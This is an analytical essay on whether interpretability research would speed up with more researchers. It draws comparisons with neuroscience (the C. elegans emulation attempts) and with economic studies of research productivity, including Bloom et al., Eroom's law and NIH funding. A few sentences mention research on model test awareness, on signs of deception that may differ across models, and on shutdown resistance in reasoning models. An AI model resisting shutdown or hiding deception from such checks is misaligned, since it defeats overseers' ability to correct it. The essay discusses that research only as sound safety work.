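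According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. If *n* neurons require 2^*n* experiments, running experiments a million times faster lets a researcher handle only about 20 more neurons, since 2^20 is about a million. Real networks may be much easier than the worst case, and partial understanding does not require testing every combination. Olah said in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that researchers understood some chunks of networks well enough to write the weights by hand, but he expected building up from those small parts to large networks to be a struggle.

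Biologists, like interpretability researchers, have difficulty turning data into explanations. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that recording from brains has advanced greatly over the past decade while a theory linking neural computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive". *A dynamical perspective* makes a similar point about molecular biology, where researchers have measured gene activity in many single cells but often cannot explain how the genes control one another. Because these fields share the problem, it does not make a year of work on a neural network worth less than a year on a cell or a brain. But it limits how much easy access to the network can add to the value of that year, because access speeds up only data collection.

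### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the whole worm. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes more than 25 years of attempts. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University produced a virtual worm that reacted to pokes on the head but did little else. The group did not know the electrical properties of the real connections, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. According to *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a model published in 2024 included 136 of the 302 neurons, could only zigzag forward and did not learn.

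A wiring diagram does not amount to understanding, as the worm is often taken to show. However, the biologists never had the kind of access that interpretability researchers have. Their map showed which neurons were connected, but not how strong the connections were or how much input each neuron needed to fire. For decades, the main way to measure such properties was to attach electrodes to about three neurons at a time. The worm is therefore weaker evidence than the microprocessor that access is not enough for understanding, and it also shows how useful it is to have a neural network's weights.

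Only a small part of neuroscience tried this task and failed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain's internal workings in a computer. That makes the field about as small as interpretability.

A successful simulation would not necessarily bring understanding, either. Anyone with an AI model's parameters can run the model exactly, but running it does not explain how it works. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a simulation based on the worm's wiring to a virtual fruit fly's body, and trained another network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, although the combination was biologically meaningless. Biologists have also learned a good deal about the worm without simulating all of it. A 2026 MIT study, reported by SoylentNews,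 identified what each of ten neurons does as the worm turns towards smells it likes and away from those it doesn't.

### Findings that lapse when models are replaced

Cells and brains evolve so slowly that biologists can build on findings from decades ago, although individual animals differ. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares the FlyWire map with an earlier partial map of another fly's brain. It reports that the cell types and strong connections mostly matched, but the exact connection strengths varied surprisingly widely. Dorkenwald and colleagues still expect their map of one fly to help people study any wild-type fly.

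With AI models the situation is reversed, because every copy of a model is identical, but its developer may replace it within months with one that has different parameters. A finding about the old model remains true of that model but may not apply to the models in use.

Some findings last longer than others. The fact that neuron 447 in InceptionV1 detects cars is useless for other networks, which will represent cars somewhere else. Knowing that image classifiers tend to develop car detectors is more widely useful, and the methods for finding these detectors can work on many networks.

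The millions of features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet are specific to that model and can't simply be looked up in a successor. When its researchers studied test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they had to find the relevant direction in the new model, but they could use an existing method. Sparse autoencoders are useful outside AI too. Ba's group used a type of sparse autoencoder on brain recordings to separate two signals carried by the same dopamine neurons.

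General findings can also survive a change of model. For example, Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that language models seem to store facts in something like a database in their early layers. It is less clear whether more specific findings will last. Wiblin raised the possibility that signs of deception learned from past models would look different in a new one, which matters a great deal if people want to use them to check new models for safety.

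New models occasionally make interpretability work easier. Nanda's project on shutdown resistance needed little computing power because reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. He warned that this advantage is "very fragile", because developers could train models in ways that make the written reasoning less informative.

### What the gap looks like after five years

A rough calculation can combine the advantage of easy experiments with the loss of findings over time. The calculation here assumes, without measurements, that one year of interpretability is worth ten years of neuroscience and that a third of interpretability's findings lapse each year. It also assumes that all findings took equal effort and that neuroscience findings do not lapse.

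Let *K* be the number of interpretability researcher-years whose findings still apply, and *N* the number of researchers working that year. Then

*K* next year = (2/3) × *K* this year + *N*.

In the slow-growth estimate, interpretability starts with 1,050 researcher-years, all still useful, and 200 researchers. Neuroscience starts with 1.2 million researcher-years and adds 35,000 a year. The raw ratio of neuroscience to interpretability is about 1,140. Counting each interpretability year as ten neuroscience years reduces it to 114. The table gives the ratio after that correction.

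| Years from now | Nothing lapses, 200 researchers | A third lapses each year, 200 researchers | A third lapses each year, field grows 21% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 114 | 114 |
| 1 | 99 | 137 | 137 |
| 3 | 79 | 178 | 153 |
| 5 | 67 | 209 | 132 |

If findings last, the effective gap falls by about 40% in five years. If a third of them stop being useful each year and the field stays the same size, the gap nearly doubles. If the field grows by 21% a year instead, the stock of useful work just returns to its starting level, but the gap still widens because neuroscience grows too.

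With a constant workforce, the stock approaches *N* divided by the lapse rate, or 600 researcher-years here. The field never has much more than three years' worth of current work to build on, however long it exists. Doubling the workforce would eventually double that stock, so when findings lapse quickly, the number of people working now matters more than the field's history.

The starting figure of 1,050 researcher-years is generous, because earlier findings will have been lapsing too. If they lapsed at the same rate while the field grew by 21% a year, only about 335 of those researcher-years would still be useful today. With 200 researchers, the gap would then fall from about 360 to about 240 over five years. Whether the gap widens or narrows can therefore depend on the assumed starting stock.

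The choice of comparison matters even more. We assumed earlier that a tenth of neuroscience is about how networks of neurons compute. Counting only that tenth would divide every ratio in the table by ten. Today's ratio would then be about 11, and interpretability's small size would explain much less of its slow progress.

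## How do economists measure what extra research effort yields?

Researcher-years measure how much work has gone into each field, but not how much sooner people would understand neural networks if more researchers studied them. Economists have studied how extra research effort affects progress, both in particular technologies and in whole economies. Their methods can be used to calculate what a larger workforce might achieve, but the answer depends on numbers that nobody has measured for interpretability.

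### Growth as effort times productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided growth into two parts:

growth rate = research effort × research productivity

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. The growth rate is the percentage by which a technology or an economy improves in a year. If 100 researchers once improved a product by 5% a year and it now takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

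Many economic models assume that research productivity stays constant. A fixed number of researchers could then keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever, and permanently doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption.

They usually had figures for research spending, not for the number of researchers, so they divided spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A laboratory that spends $10 million when graduates earn $50,000 could hire 200 graduates, so its research effort is 200. If it spends $20 million after graduates' pay has doubled, its effort is still 200. This measure counts equipment as well as people, and it gives less weight to less able researchers as long as employers pay them less.

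Applied to interpretability, the method would count money spent on computing power as if it had paid for people. At a graduate wage of $100,000, a field that spent $100 million a year would count as 1,000 researchers, even if it employed only 200. Dividing both interpretability spending and the NIH budget by the same wage leaves their ratio unchanged in any one year. The wage adjustment matters for comparisons over time, since spending can rise just because AI researchers have become more expensive.

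### Chips, crops and the American economy

The best-known example from Bloom, Jones and colleagues is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They treat this growth as a steady 35% or so a year, compounded continuously, from 1971 to 2014. In the American Economic Review (2020), they report that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If research productivity had stayed constant, chips would have been improving 18 times as fast by the end of the period.

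The factor depends on which research is counted. It is 8 if each company's spending is multiplied by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26 under one of the broader definitions.

For crops, Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of average yields on American farms with spending on research into better seeds. For the economy as a whole, they used growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not account for.

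| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

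The crop results depend on what counts as research. When Bloom and colleagues included work on pesticides and other crop protection, research productivity fell less, and for cotton it rose by 1.3% a year. Across the whole economy, research productivity falls by an average of about 5% a year, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

Economists also looked at individual companies to check whether research productivity was falling only because researchers had spread across more products. Among 469 American companies with three decades of sales data, average research productivity fell by a factor of nine, and it rose at only about 12% of them.

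These falls come mostly from the rise in effort. For the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold, and slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two in the 41-fold fall. When growth is roughly steady, this method always finds that productivity has fallen by about as much as effort has risen. Whether that is bad news depends on whether it was reasonable to expect steady percentage growth.

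### When researchers find as much as before and productivity still halves

Suppose a field has a constant staff of 100 researchers. It starts with 100 units of knowledge and adds 10 units a year, so its knowledge grows by 10% in the first year. Ten years later it has 200 units, and adding 10 more increases its knowledge by only 5%. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, has halved, even though each researcher still adds a tenth of a unit a year.

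Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage. They call this "just a convenient definition" and write that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark.

Changing the definition of an idea can reverse a result. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues redid the chip calculation in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the research effort, so research productivity rose about 64,000-fold on that definition. Transistor counts can't be used to tell which definition is right, because a steady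 flow of ideas that each add a percentage produces the same curve as a growing flow of ideas that each add a fixed number.

However, research productivity in crops has still fallen sharply when measured by absolute gains instead of percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues point out that yields have grown by about the same amount each year, so their percentage growth has slowed. With effort on corn seeds up 23-fold, extra bushels per unit of effort have fallen about 23-fold, which is less than the 52-fold fall in the table but still very large. The choice of definition matters much more for chips, because the number of transistors grew so much, than for something that has only doubled.

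Guzey and colleagues also criticise the study for switching between definitions, using percentages for crops but years of life gained for medicine. The switch makes it hard to compare the size of the fall across cases, but doesn't explain why so many cases show a fall.

### Disputes about the data

Guzey and colleagues think TFP is a bad measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though Italian technology clearly did not get worse over that half-century. TFP also responds to recessions, management and how well an economy allocates its workers, and it misses most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia. This is a strong objection to the 41-fold figure, but the evidence on chips and crops does not depend on TFP.

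They also tried to show that different assumptions could make the chip result disappear. They started with the narrower 8-fold estimate and halved it to 4 by supposing that semiconductor research had spread to other products, such as solar cells and sensors. They then cut it to 1 by supposing that software companies had attracted the most talented people, leaving semiconductor researchers a quarter as productive on average. Finally, they supposed that ageing companies had become half as efficient, which would mean that ideas had become twice as easy to find. They do not believe this conclusion, and call it "extremely unlikely" that the research needed to double chip density stayed constant. They wanted to show that several moderate errors could multiply into a large one. But the last two adjustments explain why each researcher achieves less. Weaker recruits and slow organisations also matter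 to a funder who wants to know what another 1,000 researchers would achieve.

José Luis Ricón, on his blog Nintil, checked whether the result reflected growing inefficiency at Intel, which dominates the spending data. Between 1996 and 2015 Intel's research budget grew 6.7-fold and that of its competitor AMD grew 2.4-fold, but AMD's processors later improved faster. Ricón therefore left out chip designers and counted only the manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply equipment. Their spending rose about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or 8-fold after adjusting for wages, and he concluded that the original result stands. An 8-fold rise over 20 years is steeper than the original 18-fold rise over 43 years, although TSMC was a much smaller company at the start.

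Ricón doubts that the result is as alarming as it sounds. If science has always needed exponentially growing effort to maintain steady growth, then a fall in measured productivity is normal. He thinks studying the obstacles in each field and the cost of removing them would be more useful. That seems right for interpretability, where funders could not use a general rate of decline to decide whether to spend money on people, computing power or access to models.

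Bloom expects individual fields to slow down. In an interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, he says the question is whether enough new fields appear to offset the slowdown. Interpretability is a new field, whereas corn breeding and chip manufacturing were already well established when his data begin. The figures for corn and chips are therefore better evidence about a mature interpretability field than about the field's next few years.

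#### Are researchers getting less able?

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that a substantial part of the fall in research productivity comes from changes in who becomes a researcher. If the people best suited to research enter first, each expansion brings in less suited people, and average productivity falls even if ideas are no harder to find. They estimated the size of this effect from data on earnings in different sectors and concluded that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially.

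They describe the effect as transitional because research cannot take up a growing share of the workforce forever. Once the share stops rising, this cause of falling productivity should stop too. Bloom and colleagues thought they had already allowed for ability, because weaker researchers earn less and so add less to measured effort. That works only where pay follows ability closely. Ricón doubts that it does in universities, but he expects companies to match pay to ability better.

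Growth may lower the average ability of interpretability researchers only slightly. A field of 200 could grow to 2,000 by recruiting from machine learning, which is far larger, and the next 1,800 people need not be much less able than the first 200. But if it recruited mainly from the much smaller field of AI safety, average ability might fall faster, and other safety work would lose good people.

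#### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to use?

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used patents to separate finding ideas from profiting from them. They tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years. The average number of patents per unit of research input rose, and the percentage increase in patents that came with a 1% increase in research input was flat or rising. Firms with faster patent growth also continued to have faster productivity growth. But the growth not explained by patents declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

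This is the best evidence here that extra research can keep producing output at a steady rate. But patents vary in how much knowledge they represent, and firms may now patent smaller advances. Counting interpretability papers has the same weakness. If twice as many researchers publish twice as many papers, the field's understanding of networks may still have grown by much less.

### Separating the effect of people from the effect of knowledge

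Research productivity combines two questions that are worth separating. One is how much researchers get in one another's way when more of them work at the same time. The other is whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had proposed an equation in 1995 that gives each its own parameter:

new knowledge per year = *θ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

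*L* is the number of researchers and *A* is the amount of knowledge they already have. *θ* (theta) is a constant that covers everything else, such as how difficult the subject is and how good the equipment is.

The duplication parameter, *λ* (lambda), is the elasticity of new knowledge with respect to the number of researchers. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much. If it is 0.5, they find only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them pursue the same idea or take on less promising projects. One more researcher adds *λ* times what the average researcher produces.

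The knowledge parameter, *φ* (phi), combines two opposing effects. Discoveries raise *φ* by providing tools and concepts for finding more, and lower it by using up the easiest problems. *φ* is positive if the first effect is larger and negative if the second is. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short post from an online forum on progress, argues that both effects are real and that growth depends on the balance between them. Ricón argues for optimism about *φ*. He points out that a particle collider is far more complicated than Marie Curie's laboratory, but physicists now have computers and better materials to build one. He says he has no good explanation for why problems should get harder faster than tools improve.

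In the example of the field that added 10 units a year with a constant staff, *φ* is 0, meaning that old knowledge neither helped nor hindered new discoveries. Measured research productivity still halved. Research productivity falls as knowledge grows whenever *φ* is below 1, but each researcher finds less in absolute terms only if *φ* is below 0.

#### What values have economists found?

Economists don't agree on the value of *λ*. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, statistically summarized earlier studies because the published results varied so much that the size of the duplication effect was hard to tell. Bloom and colleagues set *λ* at 1 in their main calculations and tried 0.75 as a check. The lower value reduced the annual fall in research productivity from 6.8% to 5.1% for chips and from 5.3% to 4.1% for the US economy. They did not estimate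 0.75 from data, so it is not a finding of theirs. They also mention work in which *λ* could exceed 1, because researchers in a larger network learn from one another.

Estimates of *φ* disagree even about its sign. In *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, Neves and Sequeira (2018) reviewed studies of how existing knowledge affects new research and concluded that the benefit is large, but with *φ* below 1. If *λ* is 1, the results of Bloom and colleagues imply a *φ* of about 0.8 for chips, −2.4 for the US economy and −6.2 for corn when only seed research counts. If *λ* is 0.75, the figure for the economy rises to about −1.6, so an error in *λ* causes an error in *φ*.

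The value of *φ* also depends on the unit of knowledge. Progress in chips can be measured by how many transistors fit on a given area or by how narrow they are. Halving the width fits four times as many into the same area, so narrowness grows at half the percentage rate of density. The same history therefore gives a *φ* of 0.8 when measured by density and 0.6 when measured by narrowness. *λ* doesn't depend on the unit, because doubling the staff changes the pace of work by the same factor in any unit.

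For interpretability, *λ* is much more useful than *φ* because the effect of a larger workforce on the time needed to reach a particular goal depends only on *λ*. The value of *φ* depends on how understanding is measured, and nobody knows whether to count features, circuits, successful predictions or something else. Each measure would give a different *φ*.

### What ten times as many people would achieve

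Consider how long a field takes to find one small piece of knowledge. The time is the size of the piece divided by the amount found per year, which is *θ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*. If the workforce becomes ten times larger, that piece takes 1/10^*λ* as long. The same is true of every later piece, so the whole task speeds up by the same factor. As long as the workforce stays constant while the task lasts,

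time to reach a fixed level of knowledge is proportional to *L*^(−*λ*).

*φ* affects how long the task takes in the first place. After a field doubles its knowledge, the next doubling requires twice as much new knowledge, but researchers find it at 2^*φ* times the previous rate. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1−*φ*) times as long as the last one, which is the same time if *φ* is 1, 15% longer if *φ* is 0.8, and twice as long if *φ* is 0.

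The value of *φ* makes a large difference over several doublings. If Anthropic had found 3% of the concepts in a model after one year of work with a constant staff, finding the remaining 97% would take about 32 more years with *φ* at 0, but about one more year with *φ* at 0.8. Both figures depend on counting each feature as an equal piece of understanding, which is doubtful.

Suppose 200 people could complete an interpretability task in 20 years. The table shows what would happen if 2,000 people worked on it from the start.

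| *λ* | Years with 2,000 people | Researcher-years used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4,000 |
| 0.75 | 3.6 | 7,100 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 12,600 |
| 0.25 | 11.2 | 22,500 |

Even with a *λ* of 0.5, well short of proportional returns, the task takes less than a third of the time, saving nearly 14 years. But the field uses more than three times as many researcher-years, which at $500,000 each raises the cost from $2 billion to about $6.3 billion. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon people need the result. If AI developers are going to deploy dangerous systems within ten years, finishing the task in 20 may be of little use, even at the lower cost. Getting the full tenfold speed-up would take about 4,300 people if *λ* is 0.75, and 20,000 if it is 0.5.

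In the earlier invented example, growing the field from 500 people to 5,000 cut a 200-year task to 20 years. With the same correction, using a *λ* of 0.75, the larger field would need about 36 years.

All of this rests on assumptions that are unlikely to hold exactly:

- The new researchers are as productive as the old ones from their first day. In reality they need training, and experienced people have to provide it.
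- People can divide up the work. Some experiments can't begin until others have finished, however many people are waiting.
- *λ* is the same for the first extra researcher and the last. Bloom and colleagues think duplication is probably worse when a field expands suddenly than when it expands gradually, so a tenfold jump could have a lower *λ* than past growth would suggest.
- Computing power and access to models grow along with the workforce. If 2,000 people had to share the hardware of 200, many of them would have little to do.
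- Findings do not lapse. If a fixed share of them stops being useful each year, a field with a constant staff may level off before it finishes the task. With *φ* at 0 and *λ* at 0.75, ten times as many people would raise that ceiling 5.6-fold, which could decide whether the field ever succeeds.
- The task is possible. The calculation can shorten 20 years to four, but it can't help if no amount of work would produce the explanation people want.

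### Is understanding a network a level or a growth rate?

Chip makers wanted the number of transistors to keep doubling, so percentage growth was a sensible measure of their progress. Someone studying how a particular model recalls facts has a fixed goal, and the work is done once they understand it well enough. For a goal like this, it doesn't matter that each year's findings are a smaller percentage of what the field already knows.

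Some measures of understanding, such as the share of a model's features that researchers have found, can't keep growing by a constant percentage because they can't exceed 100%. If that share rises by three percentage points a year, it doubles in the year it goes from 3% to 6% but grows by only 6% in the year it goes from 50% to 53%. If the number of researchers stayed constant, dividing the growth rate by that number would make them seem far less productive in the later year, although they found the same number of features in both. Gao's proposed test, which replaces a network's activations with those that explanations predict, has a similar limit if it is scored by how much of the original performance remains.

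But the level that matters for safety may keep rising. Developers replace their models, and the new ones may contain more concepts and more complicated circuits. If understanding has to keep up, the field needs a growth rate after all. Each time the required knowledge doubles, the field must find twice as much per year to keep pace. Its existing knowledge raises output by a factor of 2^*φ*, and additional people have to supply the rest, so the workforce must grow by a factor of

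2^((1−*φ*)/*λ*).

With *λ* at 0.75 and *φ* at 0, a field needs about 2.5 times as many people each time its knowledge doubles to keep knowledge growing at the same rate. If the required knowledge doubled every year, a field of 200 would need about 20,000 people after five years. With *φ* at 0.8, it would need about 500. A constant workforce can keep up only if *φ* is at least 1, which is higher than Neves and Sequeira's review suggests.

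The knowledge needed to understand AI models probably grows more slowly than the models do, because methods and general findings can carry over to new models. Discovering general principles is much closer to reaching a fixed level of knowledge than to maintaining a growth rate, so a larger workforce would get there sooner, by the factors in the table. Checking every part of every new frontier model is closer to maintaining a growth rate, which a single expansion of the field could not sustain.

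## Did biology speed up in proportion as researchers and money were added?

In the earlier example, a workforce ten times larger finished a 20-year task in 2 to 11 years, depending on the duplication parameter *λ*. Biology is an obvious place to estimate *λ* because the field has expanded so much. But progress in biology can mean new drugs, longer lives or a better understanding of what genes do, and extra effort has affected each differently.

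### New drugs per dollar

The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending has halved about every nine years since 1950, according to a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues that is summarised in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell puts the total fall between 1950 and 2010 at about a hundredfold after inflation. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, because computer chips improved over the same period while drug research became less efficient.

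The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between about 20 and 30 drugs a year until around 2010, so the fall in approvals per dollar came from rising spending. As Scannell says, a count of approvals is a crude measure. An FDA approval today does not mean the same as one in the 1960s, and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 helped billions of people, while most new drugs are only slightly better than existing ones.

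Bloom and colleagues found a smaller but still large fall. They measured research effort by dividing the industry's research spending by graduates' wages, and found that it rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. New drugs per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold fall by 2014. Scannell's rate, a halving every nine years, would have produced a 17-fold fall by 2007. This difference probably arises partly because Scannell adjusted spending for inflation rather than for graduates' wages, which rose faster than prices.

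These figures count drugs, so the fall in productivity means that each unit of effort produced fewer of them. The objection that productivity can halve while each researcher finds as much as before applies only when output is measured as percentage growth. If effort rose ninefold and output per unit of effort fell to a fifth, annual approvals rose only 1.8-fold.

But this does not settle the value of *λ*. If the whole shortfall came from researchers duplicating one another's work, *λ* would be about 0.27, and a tenfold larger workforce would work only 1.9 times as fast. If it came from companies using up the easiest drugs first, *λ* could still be 1. With *λ* at 1, ten times as many researchers would have found the same drugs in a tenth of the time, even though later drugs needed more work. Telling these cases apart requires knowing why drugs became so expensive.

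### Why drugs became so expensive

Scannell doubts that drug companies have run out of ideas. They still have plenty of untried compounds and biological targets, but proving that one of them helps patients has become harder and less profitable.

One reason is competition from old drugs. When a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell copies, called generics, often for about a tenth of the price of a new branded drug. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. A new antidepressant has to compete with many cheap and effective ones, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where past research has mostly failed.

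Those diseases are also hard to study outside patients. Companies test candidate drugs on animals, on cells or in computer models before giving them to people. These tests help only if they rank candidates much as trials in patients would, a property Scannell calls *predictive validity*. He argues that it generally matters more than being able to test tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates.

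As a made-up example, suppose 1% of drug candidates work. A good laboratory test passes 80% of the candidates that work and 5% of those that don't, so about 14% of the drugs that go on to human trials succeed. A poor test passes 50% of the candidates that work and 40% of those that don't, so only about 1.2% succeed. If the company puts a hundred times as many candidates through the poor test, it has a hundred times as many drugs to pay to try on patients, but still only about 1.2% of them work.

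Good laboratory tests also tend to lose their commercial value. Animal tests for high blood pressure identified drugs that worked well in people, but those drugs became cheap generics, and companies had little reason to look for more blood pressure drugs. Poor tests can remain in use for decades because nobody has anything better. Some productive methods are also no longer considered ethical. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people now.

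The long fall stopped around 2010, and annual approvals have roughly doubled since. Scannell attributes part of the recovery to genetics, which lets researchers identify patients who share a biological fault and build better laboratory tests for it. This has worked best for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. Each new drug therefore has fewer potential patients, so the number of approvals overstates the recovery.

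Much of this history does not apply to interpretability. Researchers don't need a clinical trial to publish an explanation of a circuit, and old explanations don't make new ones unprofitable the way cheap generics do with new drugs. The point about predictive validity is more relevant. Researchers can extract millions of features from a model, but their tests for checking explanations are still weak, as Gao pointed out. If weak tests are the main limit on progress, people who develop better tests will help more than people who propose more explanations.

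### Years of life saved per paper

Approvals measure the industry's output, not its effect on health. Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life gained as death rates from particular diseases fell. For each disease, they multiplied its share of all deaths by the average years of life lost per death from it, and by the percentage fall in its death rate.

Research spending on a single disease is hard to find, so they measured effort by the number of papers on that disease in PubMed. They also used a narrower count of papers on clinical trials. They measured output in years of life rather than percentages because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years each decade. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950.

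The last column of the table shows the change in annual output, which is the rise in effort divided by the fall in output per unit of effort.

| Output | Measure of effort | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in output per unit of effort | Annual output at the end, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Spending divided by wages | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 1.8 |
| Years of life, all cancers | All papers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 2.9 |
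| Years of life, all cancers | Clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold | 2.9 |
| Years of life, breast cancer | All papers | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 0.7 |
| Years of life, breast cancer | Clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold | 0.7 |
| Years of life, heart disease | All papers | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 1.0 |
| Years of life, heart disease | Clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold | 1.0 |

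For heart disease, the number of years of life gained annually was about the same at the end of the period as at the start, even though the number of papers had risen fivefold. Annual gains for breast cancer fell by almost 30%, while those for cancer as a whole nearly tripled.

The cancer figures also depend heavily on how effort is measured. If the tripling came entirely from extra research, its elasticity was about 0.85 with respect to all papers, which is close to proportional, but only about 0.4 with respect to clinical trials. The choice of years matters too. The annual gain from falling cancer mortality peaked around 1990, at more than 100 years of life per 1,000 people, and was around 60 in the 2000s. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain per clinical trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one.

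Changes in smoking also affected these death rates, as people smoked less, and a discovery can take decades to reach patients. Bloom and colleagues measured progress against cancer by the share of patients who survived for five years after diagnosis, which can rise simply because doctors diagnose the disease earlier. Scientists may also have divided the same work into more papers. The figures are therefore good evidence that health did not improve in proportion to the growth of the medical literature, but weak evidence about what one more researcher would have achieved.

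### What extra grants bought

Long-run trends don't show what would have happened with less money. Even the sudden doubling of the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003 doesn't show this, because there was no otherwise identical agency with a flat budget to compare it with.

*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, 2009) treats the doubling of the NIH budget as a warning about rapid growth. Laboratories took on more young scientists while budgets were rising, and these scientists then had to compete for grants from a budget that had stopped growing. Freeman and Van Reenen argued for steadier increases, but their criticism of how the money arrived doesn't show how much science it produced.

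Better evidence on that comes from how the NIH awards grants. Panels of scientists score applications by subject, but separate institutes, each responsible for certain diseases, pay for the research. Some institutes can afford to fund applications whose scores would be too low at others. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used these differences in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019) to separate the effect of money from the quality of the science. They found that additional NIH funding led private companies to obtain more patents, often for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address.

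This is evidence that extra funding produces more patents, though it does not establish that doubling the budget would double them. It also shows a limitation of the table, which divides the years of life saved from one disease by the number of papers about that disease and so misses benefits elsewhere.

Money has less effect when scientists have to change subject to get it. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied which scientists applied when the NIH set aside funds for a particular topic, as it sometimes does. Those whose previous work was further from the topic needed substantially more money to switch to it. A funder trying to build up a small field therefore has to pay for the research and also pay recruits from distant fields extra to change direction. For interpretability, machine-learning researchers should be cheaper to attract than the neuroscientists Amodei hopes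 will join, although neuroscientists may bring more new ideas.

### Genes whose function nobody knows

Patents and drugs are indirect evidence of understanding, because doctors can use a drug without knowing why it works, and a disease can remain incurable after biologists find its cause. A more direct measure is the share of genes whose function biologists know. Most genes carry instructions for making a protein, and a gene's function is what that protein does, such as speeding up a chemical reaction or switching other genes on.

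When two teams published drafts of the human genome in 2001, one could name or predict a function for about 40% of the protein-coding genes and the other for about 58%. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (Feuermann, Mi and colleagues, 2025) raised the figure to about 82%. The share has grown by 1 to 1.75 percentage points a year. At that rate, the remaining 18%, or about 3,600 genes, would take another 10 to 18 years.

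That projection could be wrong in either direction. The earlier teams mostly assigned each gene to one broad category, whereas the new compendium can list several specific functions with the experiments that support them, so the percentages understate how much biologists have learned. But knowing one function of a gene is far from knowing everything it does, and the remaining genes may be the hardest.

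Part of the recent progress came from combining old results. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports direct experimental evidence for 68% of human genes. Feuermann and colleagues added the rest by building family trees of related genes in different species and working out when each function probably evolved. This let them assign functions to the human gene *ATG7*, for example, partly from experiments on mice and yeast. They used findings from more than 175,000 papers, most of them about organisms other than humans. Interpretability researchers would benefit from a similar way to transfer findings between models, but models have no family tree linking each feature to its counterparts.

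#### Yeast should have been easier

Baker's yeast is single-celled and grows quickly, and its genes are easy to remove. In 1996 it became the first organism with a cell nucleus to have its genome fully sequenced. At the time, biologists could assign a function to only about 40% of its genes, according to *From Petri Plates to Petri Nets, a revolution in yeast biology*.

*Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* (Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues, 2023) reports that the main yeast database still listed 932 genes for proteins of unknown function, about 14% of the 6,691 protein-coding genes in the analysis. The share is similar in another species, fission yeast. *PomBase in 2026* (Carme, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) counts 616 of the species' 5,058 genes, or 12%, as having no known role.

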